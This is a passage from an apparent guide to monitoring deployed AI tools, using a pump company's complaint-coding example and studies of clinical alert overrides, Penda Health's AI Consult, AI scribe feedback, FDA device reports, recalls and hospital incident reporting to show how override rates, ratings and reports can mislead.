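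Suppose the pump company's tool gets 2% of codes wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the wrong codes and reject 1% of the right ones. Later the tool's error rate rises to 4%, and reviewers become less careful, catching only 40% of the wrong codes while still rejecting 1% of the right ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong codes from the tool | 210 | 420 |
| Wrong codes that reviewers catch | 168 | 168 |
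| Right codes that reviewers reject | 103 | 101 |
| Total overrides | 271 | 269 |
| Override rate | 2.58% | 2.56% |
| Wrong codes that reviewers accept | 42 | 252 |

The override rate stays near 2.6%, yet six times as many of the tool's errors now enter the company's files.

In the formula, the override rate is also very sensitive to *u*, because right codes outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1 at the start. If reviewers began to reject 2% of right codes instead of 1%, the override rate would rise from 2.6% to 3.6%. To produce the same rise, the tool's error rate would have to increase from 2% to more than 3.2%. Needless rejections also add errors to the file, because a reviewer who changes a right code usually replaces it with a wrong one.

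In practice *d* can be low. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues studied an earlier version of Penda's tool in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026). A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 patient records and found harmful advice in 115. In 67 of these, the advice appeared in the clinician's final notes, so clinicians kept it out only 42% of the time. Even this may overstate how often they recognised the danger, because a clinician who ignores all advice also keeps out the harmful part. In 62% of all the records, clinicians changed nothing after receiving the tool's advice.

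A company can't work out three unknown quantities from the override rate alone. It can estimate them by comparing the tool's code, the reviewer's code and the reference answer for each complaint in its blind audit, but the audit finds too few wrong codes each month to estimate *d* precisely.

A separate check of overridden codes helps to estimate *d*. Suppose a specialist codes 100 of the 271 overridden complaints without seeing either earlier code, and finds that the tool was wrong in 62. This suggests that reviewers caught about 168 errors that month. If the tool's error rate in the audit is 2%, or 210 errors, then *d* is about 80%, but if the rate is 4%, *d* is only about 40%. The company should combine several months of audits before relying on such an estimate.

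### Whether users are right to override

Researchers have studied overrides most closely for drug alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of alerts that appear when a doctor prescribes. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors used patients' records and published guidelines to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. The share they considered appropriate ranged from 29.4%, in a study of alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function, to 100%, for allergy alerts shown to doctors treating outpatients.

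Even for one type of alert, warnings that two drugs might interact, one study found none of the overrides appropriate and another found 84% appropriate. The studies used different criteria and alert systems, so these figures can't serve as a benchmark for another hospital. They do show that an override is poor evidence of a faulty alert unless someone checks whether the override was appropriate. All five studies that also examined harm to patients linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

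Users also reject good advice from newer AI tools. In the trial of Penda's tool, Agweyu and colleagues had experts assess the advice in the 1,000 serious warnings. The experts rated 918 pieces of advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians completely disregarded the advice 232 times. Even if these included all 82 pieces rated neutral or worse, they would still have disregarded sound advice 150 times.

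The experts considered 71.6% of clinicians' decisions about the advice unjustified. Only 23.2% of clinicians disregarded the advice, so the unjustified decisions must include many by clinicians who followed at least part of it. If Penda had counted every disregarded warning as a tool error, it would have greatly overestimated the tool's error rate.

### Angry comments and broken alerts

Comments can reveal faults that the override rate doesn't. At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, a student researcher reading through overrides noticed that some doctors sounded angry. One alert told doctors to check the blood level of cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system. A user replied, "cyclosporine is eye drops!" The alert's rule did not distinguish eye drops, which need no blood test, from forms that affect the whole body.

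In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) then examined the hospitals' alerts systematically. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of these rules received ten or more comments. A reviewer read up to 50 randomly chosen comments on each of the 120 rules and compared them with the patients' records and the rule's logic. The reviewer classified a rule as broken if it had produced at least one alert contrary to its stated logic, and as improvable if the logic had worked as written but left out an important fact from the patient's record. A second reviewer checked the classifications.

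Of the 120 rules examined, the reviewers found 62 that were broken, 13 that could be improved and 45 with no fault. The 75 broken or improvable rules made up 62.5% of those examined and 27% of all active rules. One broken rule warned of low potassium in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug. It also produced an alert when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed", meaning a damaged blood sample, instead of a number. After staff corrected the rule, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474.

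The researchers also tested whether software could identify the faulty rules without a person reading thousands of comments. They ranked the 120 rules in three ways:

| Ranking method | AUC | Faulty rules in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comments per alert | 0.487 | 8 |
| Share of comments with angry wording | 0.723 | 16 |
| Share of comments a trained classifier selected | 0.738 | 17 |

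AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen faulty rule above a randomly chosen sound one. Random ranking would score 0.5 and put about 12 faulty rules in the top 20. Ranking by the number of comments therefore did no better than chance. Users may comment often on a sound alert to explain why a patient is an exception.

To find angry comments, the researchers compiled a list of words, phrases and punctuation that suggested frustration. The classifier, a simple statistical program, learned from ten hand-labelled comments per rule. It performed only slightly better than the word list and took much more work to build. The hospital group now emails all the previous day's comments to the team that maintains the alerts, with the angry ones highlighted, and uses neither method as a substitute for reading them.

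This method can find a rule that has been wrong since its first day. A chart of the number of alerts would miss such a fault because the number never changes. The count of 62 broken rules may include some that worked well most of the time, because a single wrong alert was enough to make a rule "broken". It probably also leaves out some faulty rules, because the reviewers did not examine rules with fewer than ten comments.

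All of these alerts followed fixed rules, so the results may not fully apply to AI tools. A rule that omits a drug from its list makes the same mistake for every patient who takes that drug, so similar complaints accumulate. An AI tool may miscode one battery complaint and correctly code another that differs by a few words, which leaves a less obvious pattern in the comments. The study also compared different alerts, so it does not show that angry comments about one tool will increase as that tool drifts.

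### Reading comments every day

Two hospital groups later made comments part of routine monitoring. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes the process at Mass General Brigham, formerly Partners HealthCare, and Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Users left 623,270 override comments between January 2019 and June 2022, but they commented on only 1.8% of alerts at Mass General Brigham and 0.9% at Vanderbilt, so a lack of comments is weak evidence of whether an alert works.

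The researchers classified a sample of 200 comments, half from overrides and half from a separate feedback link. About 31% said the alert was wrong for the patient, in some cases because the relevant information wasn't in a form the software could read. Another 14% said the alert had reached the wrong person. But 22% only gave a clinical reason for an exception, 10% accepted the alert or supplied information it had asked for, and 5% praised it. A chart of total comments would therefore combine complaints about alerts with clinical explanations, routine responses and praise.

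A single comment can reveal a fault. One alert warned anaesthetists that a heart-surgery patient had not received a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. A user wrote that the patient had "already received beta blocker". Staff found that the software's list of beta blockers did not include carvedilol, which the patient had taken twice in the past day. After they added it, alerts fell by 97%. Aaron and colleagues had found the same drug missing from a different alert.

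Language models can reduce the amount of reading by summarising users' comments. At Vanderbilt, users wrote 85,886 comments in one year, an average of 239 for each alert. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) tested whether OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could summarise them. GPT-4 and two physicians each summarised the comments for eight alerts, which had 3,919 comments in total. Five experts then rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

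The experts rated GPT-4's summaries as more complete than the physicians', at 3.4 against 2.7. They gave both an accuracy score of 4.5 and found no invented content. Usefulness scores were similar, at 4.0 and 3.9. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so summary quality is probably a smaller obstacle now. However, the study did not test whether the summaries helped staff find broken alerts. That is a harder test, because the most valuable comment may come from only one user.

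The pump company could have a model sort each comment into a fixed set of categories and keep a link to the original text. A reviewer could then read every comment in the category "code is wrong", including the rare ones. If the model instead wrote a new summary with new categories every month, the company could not compare one month with another. Like an AI judge, the model would need regular checks on a fixed set of old comments.

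### The Mayo review and the end of masking

A rise in overrides can have a cause outside the software. At the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues reviewed about 1,500 interruptive alerts (on-screen alerts that interrupt the user's work) from January to June 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Of these 11, eight had a stable trend and three rose sharply.

One of the three alerts warned staff when a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Overrides of this alert rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one location, and came to account for almost 10% of all overridden alerts. A technical team found no errors in the alert's logic and no change to the software during the period.

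A second group, which included clinical staff and managers, found a likely explanation. Around the time of the rise, Mayo had stopped requiring Covid-19 masks except around high-risk patients, but it had not changed the alert.

The interviews also uncovered older problems. Infection-control staff had originally wanted the alert for their own monitoring, but a later version also interrupted bedside nurses. Nurses at the affected site felt the task was outside their role, and many were new to the job because of high turnover. The researchers recommended showing the alert only to infection-control staff, without interrupting anyone. Their explanation is based on timing and interviews, so they can't say how much of the rise each factor caused.

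The reviewers noticed the problem with this alert by plotting the number of alerts over time and looking for points where it began to rise or fall steeply. The level of the override rate would not have identified the alert, because users overrode the three rising alerts 95.3% of the time on average and the eight stable ones 95.0% of the time.

A very high override rate does not always mean that an alert's content is wrong. The most frequent of the eight stable alerts reminded doctors to check which medicines a new patient took at home. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and users took no action 99% of the time. Experts on the review panel explained that it often appeared when a doctor opened the medicine list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Several other alerts with high override rates existed to meet regulatory requirements.

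*Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* (2026) describes a new alert that another organisation withdrew within 10 days. It appeared 1,866 times in five days, and users dismissed it 91% of the time, a lower rate than the average for Mayo's eight stable alerts. Users also reported disruption to their work and suspected a malfunction, which gave the organisation more reason to act than the dismissal rate alone.

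### Penda Health and warnings "left in red"

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that users can change an override rate while the tool stays much the same. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda clinics in Nairobi. The tool, AI Consult, used an OpenAI language model to check clinicians' notes during each visit, and showed green for no concern, yellow for moderate concern and red for serious concern. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it.

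When a clinician changed a decision after a red warning, the tool checked the notes again. Penda called a visit "left in red" if the tool's final check in any category, such as diagnosis or treatment, was still red. A high rate of these visits could mean that clinicians did not see the warnings, did not read them or chose not to act on them.

Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to the tool. For the others, the software ran the same checks but hid the results, so researchers could calculate a left-in-red rate for both groups. At the start of the study in late January 2025, both rates were between 35% and 40%, so the warnings seemed to have little effect on what clinicians did. By the end of the study in April, the rate had fallen to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and was 40% among those who did not.

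The drop in red warnings must have come from a change in how clinicians worked, because the rate fell only among those who could see the warnings. Penda adjusted the tool's instructions during the first month, but a more lenient tool would also have lowered the rate in the group whose checks were hidden.

Coaching probably explains much of the fall. Penda's managers had reviewed the red warnings and found them generally sound, so from March they encouraged clinicians to respond. Experienced colleagues coached them weekly, and each clinician saw their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked against others'. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so coaches asked them to write during the visit, when a warning could still affect the patient's care.

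However, Penda also fixed technical problems during the first month. The tool had been slow when many clinicians used it at once, and some red warnings had not been reliably visible. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. The study can't separate the effect of these repairs from that of coaching.

The average also hid differences between clinicians. The clinician at the 10th percentile, near the best end of the group, went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none. At the 90th percentile, the rate worsened again towards the end, and the researchers suspect that these clinicians had stopped engaging with the tool. The pump company should likewise examine override rates for each reviewer, since the average can improve while a few people stop checking.

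Clinicians using the tool also made fewer mistakes before they saw a warning. The share of their visits in which the first check was red in any category fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's share stayed between 45% and 50%. A fall in warnings can therefore mean that users have learned from the tool.

The left-in-red rate was only a partial guide to the quality of care. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool reviewed a sample of visits for errors:

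| Final colour for that category | Visits with a diagnosis error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in ordering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

Visits with red warnings had more errors in diagnosis and treatment, but a third of the visits with a green result for treatment still had a treatment error. For tests, colour had no clear relationship with errors. The physicians agreed only modestly about which visits contained an error, which would make any real relationship harder to detect.

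Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors during the main period. In the first month, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only about 4% and could have been due to chance. But both the tool and the physicians assessed what clinicians had written, so a clinician can sometimes clear a warning by improving the notes without changing the patient's care.

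The later trial measured patients' health and added no incentives to use the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The trial therefore did not show that the tool benefited patients, but it did not rule out a modest benefit.

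### What a rise, a fall or a flat line can mean

At a usual override rate of 2.6%, the pump company's control limits are about 2.1% and 3.0%, so a large change would show up within a month. The next table applies the formula to several possible causes. The final column shows the number of the tool's errors that reviewers accept.

| What changes | Override rate | Overrides where the tool was wrong | Tool errors accepted |
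|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.6% | 62% | 42 |
| Tool's error rate doubles to 4% | 4.2% | 77% | 84 |
| Reviewers reject 2.6% of right codes instead of 1% | 4.1% | 39% | 42 |
| Tool's error rate halves to 1% | 1.8% | 45% | 21 |
| Reviewers catch 40% of errors instead of 80% | 1.8% | 45% | 126 |
| Reviewers reject 0.2% of right codes instead of 1% | 1.8% | 89% | 42 |
| Tool's error rate doubles and reviewers catch half as many of its errors | 2.6% | 62% | 252 |

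A rise in the override rate can mean that the tool has got worse or that reviewers are rejecting more of its correct codes. A specialist can usually tell which by blindly checking 100 overridden codes. If the tool was wrong in about 77 of them, its error rate has probably risen. If it was wrong in only 39, the company should ask what changed for the reviewers, such as new staff, unclear coding rules or a screen that makes the wrong choice easy. The rise may also be harmless, since reviewers who become more careful and catch 95% of errors would raise the rate slightly, to 2.9%.

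Checking overrides is less useful when the override rate falls, because the tool was wrong in 45% of overrides both when it improved and when reviewers became careless. To tell these apart, the specialist has to check codes that reviewers accepted. A random sample of 400 accepted codes would contain about one error if the tool had improved and about five if reviewers had become careless. One month's sample may not be enough to show which happened, but several months' samples together should be. The rate can also fall because training has taught reviewers to leave correct codes alone.

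A flat override rate may mean that nothing has changed, or that the tool is making more errors while reviewers are catching a smaller share of them. The blind audit of 400 codes would reveal the second problem, but the override rate and a check of overridden codes would not, because both depend on what reviewers notice.

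## Ratings, complaints and incident reports

A reviewer at the pump company has to accept or change every code, so the log contains a decision about each one. Nobody has to rate the tool, complain about it or report an incident. The number of these voluntary reports therefore depends on people's willingness to make them, as well as on the tool's errors and people's ability to notice them:

reports = *N* × *e* × *d* × *r*

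Here *N* is the number of outputs, *e* is the share that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong outputs that users catch, and *r* is the share of caught errors that they report. Suppose 2% of the tool's 10,500 monthly codes are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of these errors and report one in ten of the errors they catch to the software team. The team then receives about 17 reports a month, while the tool makes 210 errors. If the number of reports doubles, the tool may be making twice as many errors, or reviewers may have started to report one in five of the errors they catch.

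A company rarely knows *r*, which probably falls as reporting takes more effort. Clicking a thumbs-down icon takes a second, while an incident report means filling in a form and perhaps having an awkward conversation with a manager.

### Ratings inside a hospital's records

*Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied a language-model tool built into the patient records of an academic medical centre. Clinicians could ask it to summarise a patient's heart problems, for example, and then click thumbs up or thumbs down. Between September 2025 and April 2026 they rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. The researchers removed follow-up questions, incomplete records and test queries, which left 878 ratings, a third of them negative.

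The software logs every interaction, so the denominator is as accurate as it could be. But the ratings are still very weak evidence of how many answers were poor. The share of all answers that clinicians disliked could be anywhere from about 0.5%, if they were content with every unrated answer, to 99%, if they disliked every unrated answer.

Less extreme assumptions still leave a wide range for the share of answers users dislike. Suppose users dislike 10% of answers, and rate 5% of those they dislike but only 1.2% of the rest. For 10,000 answers, they would give 50 negative ratings and 108 positive ones, which is a rating rate of 1.6% with 32% negative, much like the hospital's figures. But the hospital would get similar figures if users disliked a third of all answers and rated those they liked and disliked equally often.

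The people who rate are also not typical users. Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, used the tool often but seldom rated it, while registered nurses rated it much more. People in different jobs also judged the answers differently:

| Role | Ratings | Share negative |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 346 | 33% |
| Registered nurse | 189 | 32% |
| Nurse practitioner | 142 | 17% |
| Patient flow coordinator | 48 | 69% |
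| Resident | 21 | 38% |

In cardiology, for example, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated, and nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. The physicians who gave reasons complained of false information and missing clinical detail. Nurse practitioners may have needed only a general summary. The overall rejection rate was 20%. It would have been about 38% if physicians had given 20 of the 50 ratings instead of 10 and each group's rejection rate had stayed the same.

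Unell and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict which answers users would rate badly. In this hospital, the user's role, the department and the name of the language model that answered predicted bad ratings better than the text of the question did. The AUC was 0.715 with only those three details and 0.618 with only the question, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Using both raised it only to 0.719.

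Users also rejected a larger share of the rated answers from GPT-4o mini (47%) than from the newer GPT-4.1 mini (26%). The newer model may well have been better, but unless the system assigned questions to the two models at random, differences in users or questions could explain part of the gap.

A hospital that wants to trend ratings should therefore do so separately for each role and department, but many of these groups will soon have too few ratings. The 878 ratings amount to about 120 a month, and at that volume the control limits around 33% are about 20% and 46%. Alternatively, the hospital could ask for a rating after a random one in fifty answers and record who declines. This would give fewer ratings from people with strong feelings and more from everyone else.

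### When error reports become a smaller share of feedback

Hyperscribe is an AI scribe made by Canvas Medical. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) analyses 107 comments from Hyperscribe users, sent between September and December 2025. Error reports fell from 78.6% of the feedback in September to 30.0% in December, while positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. The researchers, several of whom work for Canvas, take this as evidence that their fixes worked.

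The drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December, but even with so few, a drop this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the comments were independent.

Some details do suggest that the tool improved. In eight comments, users complained that the scribe had confused speakers, and one clinician found a father's psychiatric problems recorded as the patient's. The team traced this to vague instructions, rewrote them and switched to different speech-recognition software, after which users made only two more such comments. Complaints about overly brief treatment plans practically stopped after a release in November.

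Canvas also tested seven versions of the scribe on 823 cases, and the median score rose from 84% to about 95%. The first four versions, which included changes to the software's instructions and structure, all scored 83% to 84%. The jump came with newer language models. The tests support the claim that the scribe improved, but they give little evidence that fixes prompted by feedback were the main reason. They could not measure repairs to the screen controls, the subject of another 22 comments.

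Clinicians' reporting may also have changed. In seven investigations, the team decided that the scribe was working as designed and explained this to the clinician, who may then have stopped complaining about the same behaviour. The users were early adopters, and the researchers acknowledge that enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

The share of feedback that reports errors is also a poor measure of how often errors occur, because it depends on how much praise people send. If a clinic sends 30 error reports and 10 compliments one month, error reports make up 75% of its feedback. If it sends 30 error reports and 70 compliments three months later, they make up 30%. The number of error reports per 1,000 consultations doesn't depend on praise. Hyperscribe probably did improve, but its error rate may have fallen much less than the share of feedback reporting errors, which dropped from 78.6% to 30.0%.

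### What scribe users' comments can show

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined comments from a large US hospital system, where 470 physicians used Abridge's AI scribe in 50,123 consultations. The physicians sent 467 comments, fewer than one per 100 consultations. Only 55 sent any, and one sent 151. If that physician had been away for a month, the number of comments might have fallen by a third.

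The researchers set aside 77 comments unrelated to safety and used software to group the other 390 by subject. The largest group, with 72 comments, concerned drugs: misspelled names, wrong doses, or missing instructions on how to reduce a dose gradually. The second largest, with 67, concerned sleep medicine. It seems to come mainly from one sleep specialist who commented often, so its size is weak evidence that the scribe does badly in sleep clinics.

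Dai and colleagues rightly treat the comments as signs that safety problems exist, without trying to estimate how common they are. A physician who finds a wrong dose can correct the note without telling anyone. If 10% of the notes had contained an error, the 390 comments would have covered fewer than one error in twelve. But a single comment about a wrong dose is enough reason to look for more, and users may notice kinds of error that nobody thought to include in an audit.

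The pump company can chart the number of reviewers who reported a problem each month alongside the number of reports, so that a few people have less effect on the trend in its own comments. If reports rise from 17 to 40 because one reviewer sent 25, the company should read them, but it has little reason to think the tool has got worse for everyone. If 15 reviewers report problems instead of 6, something has probably changed for many of them.

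### Device reports to the FDA

More formal reports go to a regulator, such as the FDA, which keeps a public database of medical device reports called MAUDE. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events, while reporting is voluntary for patients and health professionals. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) searched MAUDE for reports on 823 AI devices and found 943 from 2010 to 2023.

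Most of the devices had no reports. Babic and colleagues calculate that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their breakdown by product type suggests a lower figure, because the four types with the most reports account for 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%. A laboratory system that identifies microbes had the most reports, with 319, followed by DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, with 275.

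These two products are not necessarily the worst. They may have many more users than the others, or their makers may report problems more carefully. MAUDE doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a rate from its reports. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives the total number of devices for the United States, but that can't replace usage counts because one device may read ten scans a week and another ten thousand.

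The reports also lack much of the information needed to find a trend or its cause. The event's location was missing from all 943, so analysts can't use them to tell whether a device fails more often in one kind of setting. This problem affects the whole database, with location missing from 90% of reports on devices in general. The event date was missing from 32% of the AI reports, so analysts could not place those in the month when the problem occurred.

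Even the categories and counts of reports can mislead. The two reports classed as deaths both involved people who used the glucose monitor. In one case the family said the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other nothing indicated that the device was involved. In a report classed as an injury, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient, but the manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst. A system for monitoring hospital patients had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right staff.

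Some failures of AI devices can't appear in such a database. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 of them have it. The device is badly wrong about the group. But no doctor who sees one healthy patient with an 80% score can call that a malfunction, because one in five such patients would be healthy even if the scores were accurate. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless, and neither they nor the manufacturer will think to report that. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also send quarterly updates on their devices' performance and on changes in how people use them.

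### Do reports give warning of recalls?

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (June 2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, compared reports with recalls for 903 AI devices. They searched MAUDE and a collection of manufacturers' safety notices issued in 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, typically about 15 months after authorisation.

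| Where the researchers found reports or notices | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 | 28% |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 | 17% |
| Neither source | 826 | 22 | 2.7% |

Devices with a report or notice were ten times as likely to be recalled as devices with neither (27% against 2.7%). Yet 22 of the 43 recalls involved devices with no record in either source, so a manufacturer that waited for such reports would have had no warning of about half the problems. The search relied on manufacturer and device names and may have missed some records. The first three rows may also overstate how well reports predict recalls, because a safety notice can be the manufacturer's announcement of the recall.

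The records of 31 devices included problems with how people used them, and 12 of those devices were recalled. After adjustment for other characteristics, these problems were associated with about three times the risk of recall, but the 95% credible interval (0.97 to 10.71) included no increase. Reports with too little information to identify the problem were associated with a similar increase. This is a reason for companies to keep vague complaints that can't be coded.

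*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) summarises two other studies of AI medical devices. One found that manufacturers had updated the software of 44.9% of AI devices for radiology, and linked some recalls and harmful events to software defects. The other covered 266 FDA reports on devices that use machine learning. Of these reports, 16% described harm and only 4% described a near miss. Near misses usually outnumber cases of harm, so most of them probably never reach the FDA.

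### Hospital incident reports

Most hospitals ask staff to report events that harmed a patient or could have, but many such events went unreported long before AI tools were common. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department estimated that these systems captured only 14% of harm to patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. In a later review, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the same office traced harm from October 2018 through hospitals' records. Hospitals had missed 49% of it, according to TechTarget.

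The fall from 86% of events missed to 49%, which TechTarget presents as an improvement, may partly reflect a wider definition of "captured". The 86% covers incident reporting systems alone, while the later review also counted events that hospitals had found through other forms of surveillance. The wider definition would reduce the share missed even if staff reported no more than before.

According to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm. Hospitals also left out events they had captured. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* describes 94 captured events, of which hospitals were required to report 15 to an outside body and reported 5. *Beyond the report*, a 2026 study of maternity care, adds that the design of the reporting system,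 the organisation's culture and the risk people see to themselves influence what they report.

With an AI tool, the reporter also has to realise that AI was involved. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (Patient Safety Authority, October 2025) describes a first search of Pennsylvania's statewide database, which found very few reports that named AI as a cause. In most of the reports the authority examined, AI had detected or tried to prevent a problem, for instance by spotting something on a scan that a person had missed. In one of the exceptions, a new AI program for a monitoring device sent staff so many notifications that they were late to notice an urgent finding.

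The authority warns that the true number may be higher. A nurse may not know that a monitor uses AI, or may not mention it in the report. A doctor may follow a poor recommendation and discover the mistake only much later, if ever. A count of reports that mention AI would also be a poor measure of AI errors, because it would include reports in which AI helped.

Another story in the same newsletter, which doesn't involve AI, shows why a lack of reports can be misleading. One Sunday night, a nurse noticed that her pager was not receiving alarms from a patient's heart monitor. She tested her colleagues' pagers, and none worked. The fault affected the whole hospital, but no other unit had reported it because nobody else had noticed that the alarms had stopped.

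### Asking for reports about AI

ECRI, a US non-profit that works on patient safety, expanded its reporting network in August 2026 to include errors by AI tools. Anyone in healthcare can report an error in confidence, whether or not it reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found, which may encourage people to report again.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. About 11 people (9%) said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are shares of respondents and can't be read as error rates, because someone who saw one wrong output in a year counts the same as someone who saw one every day. The 35% may be the most useful figure, because people who can't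 tell whether they have seen an AI error are unlikely to report one.

Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, has added an AI flag to its system for reporting safety events. According to *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), when someone uses the flag, a clinician with AI expertise, a monitor from the AI governance team and the people responsible for the tool join the usual review. They record the event's severity, its cause and the hospital's response. Concerns that don't involve safety, such as a tool that is awkward to use, go into a separate central record.

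Duke's managers can then track the number of issues and safety events by tool, location and severity. Duke manages more than 100 algorithms, and the dashboards adjust these counts for scale.

The flag still depends on someone suspecting the tool. MedStar Health, another US hospital group, has a similar option. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), MedStar's human-factors director, Raj Ratwani, calls it "a weak solution" because staff may notice a problem and blame something other than the AI. MedStar therefore also plans to test its AI tools at regular intervals.

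Software could remove part of this burden. If a hospital logs every use of its AI tools, the reporting form can list the tools that ran on the patient's record in the previous few days, with their versions and outputs. The reporter would not need to know that any of them used AI. A reviewer could then decide whether any of them contributed to the incident.

### Coding complaints so that AI errors can be found

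Most complaints and incident reports consist of free text. To count those that involve an AI error, someone has to assign each one a code, and searching for the word "AI" is a poor way to start. In the earlier example, the pump company's AI tool failed to flag a hospital's report of a silent alarm and a patient who "needed some extra attention afterwards". When the hospital calls to ask what the company concluded, it will complain that nobody replied, but it won't mention AI because it doesn't know that the company uses it.

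The company can find the error only by linking the second complaint to the first and looking up the tool's output in the log. It can do the same for any customer who writes again about the same pump. A search for phrases such as "wrong category", "no reply" or "already reported" would find more possible errors. A reviewer then has to read the messages, because a customer may also write again just to ask for a spare part.

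Regulators' codes are of little use for finding reports about AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, published in February 2026, reports that the standard names for devices include no codes specific to AI. The researchers had to screen records by hand, and the automatic text analysis they tried was not accurate enough. openFDA, the FDA's public data service, listed 10,231 device reports under "Computer Software Problem" for June to October 2026. Reporters found no suitable term for another 13,293. By far the most common term, with 250,506 reports, was for incorrect or imprecise results, which could describe a wrong diagnosis from an AI tool or a wrong reading from a faulty thermometer.

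A company therefore needs its own codes. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for hospitals that separates the trigger (what exposed a weakness), the mechanism (how the error arose), the clinical pathway (how it affected care) and the corrective action (what the hospital did about it). The table applies a version of this scheme to the hospital's second complaint.

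| Question | Code | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tool's output contribute? | Yes | Log of the first complaint |
| Who identified the tool's role? | Company investigator | The hospital did not mention AI |
| Trigger | Injury described indirectly | "Needed some extra attention" |
| Mechanism | Missed signal | The tool raised no flag |
| Effect | Safety specialist did not see the case | Review records |
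| Corrective action | Specialist assesses the case; company adds it to the test set | Investigation file |

The first question is whether the tool's output contributed, because the tool processes all 10,500 complaints and "AI involved" would be true of every one. The answers should include "yes", "possibly", "no" and "the tool helped". The last would keep cases like most of those in Pennsylvania out of the error count.

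Under Mui and colleagues' scheme, the person reporting an event describes what the tool produced and what it should have produced. Investigators later add the version and the logs. If these are missing, the review still goes ahead and records the gap as a weakness to correct. Two clinicians applied the scheme to five example cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. This is a weak test because both had helped write the paper and real reports are often much less clear.

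The outcome of the investigation needs its own code. The Canvas team had separate codes for faults it had fixed, requests for new features, requests for a different set-up, and cases where the scribe had worked as designed. It also had codes for complaints that needed more information from the clinician or longer technical research. With such codes, the pump company can chart confirmed errors separately from other complaints.

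Several reports may describe the same event. Ren and colleagues began with 686 relevant safety notices, and only 179 remained after they removed duplicates. The pump company should give each event a number, attach every report about it, and count events rather than reports. An event that a nurse, a patient and a lawyer all complain about would then count once.

Software can help draw up the list of codes. When Dai and colleagues first grouped their comments automatically, the software left 148 of the 467 ungrouped, although many of those clearly concerned safety. The groups became clearer after the researchers removed the irrelevant comments and ran the software again. The company should use such groups to choose its codes and then keep the codes fixed.

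A language model can also flag complaints for a person to read. Like an AI judge, it may flag more of them after the model is updated, even if the tool being monitored has not changed, so the chart should include only cases that a person has confirmed.

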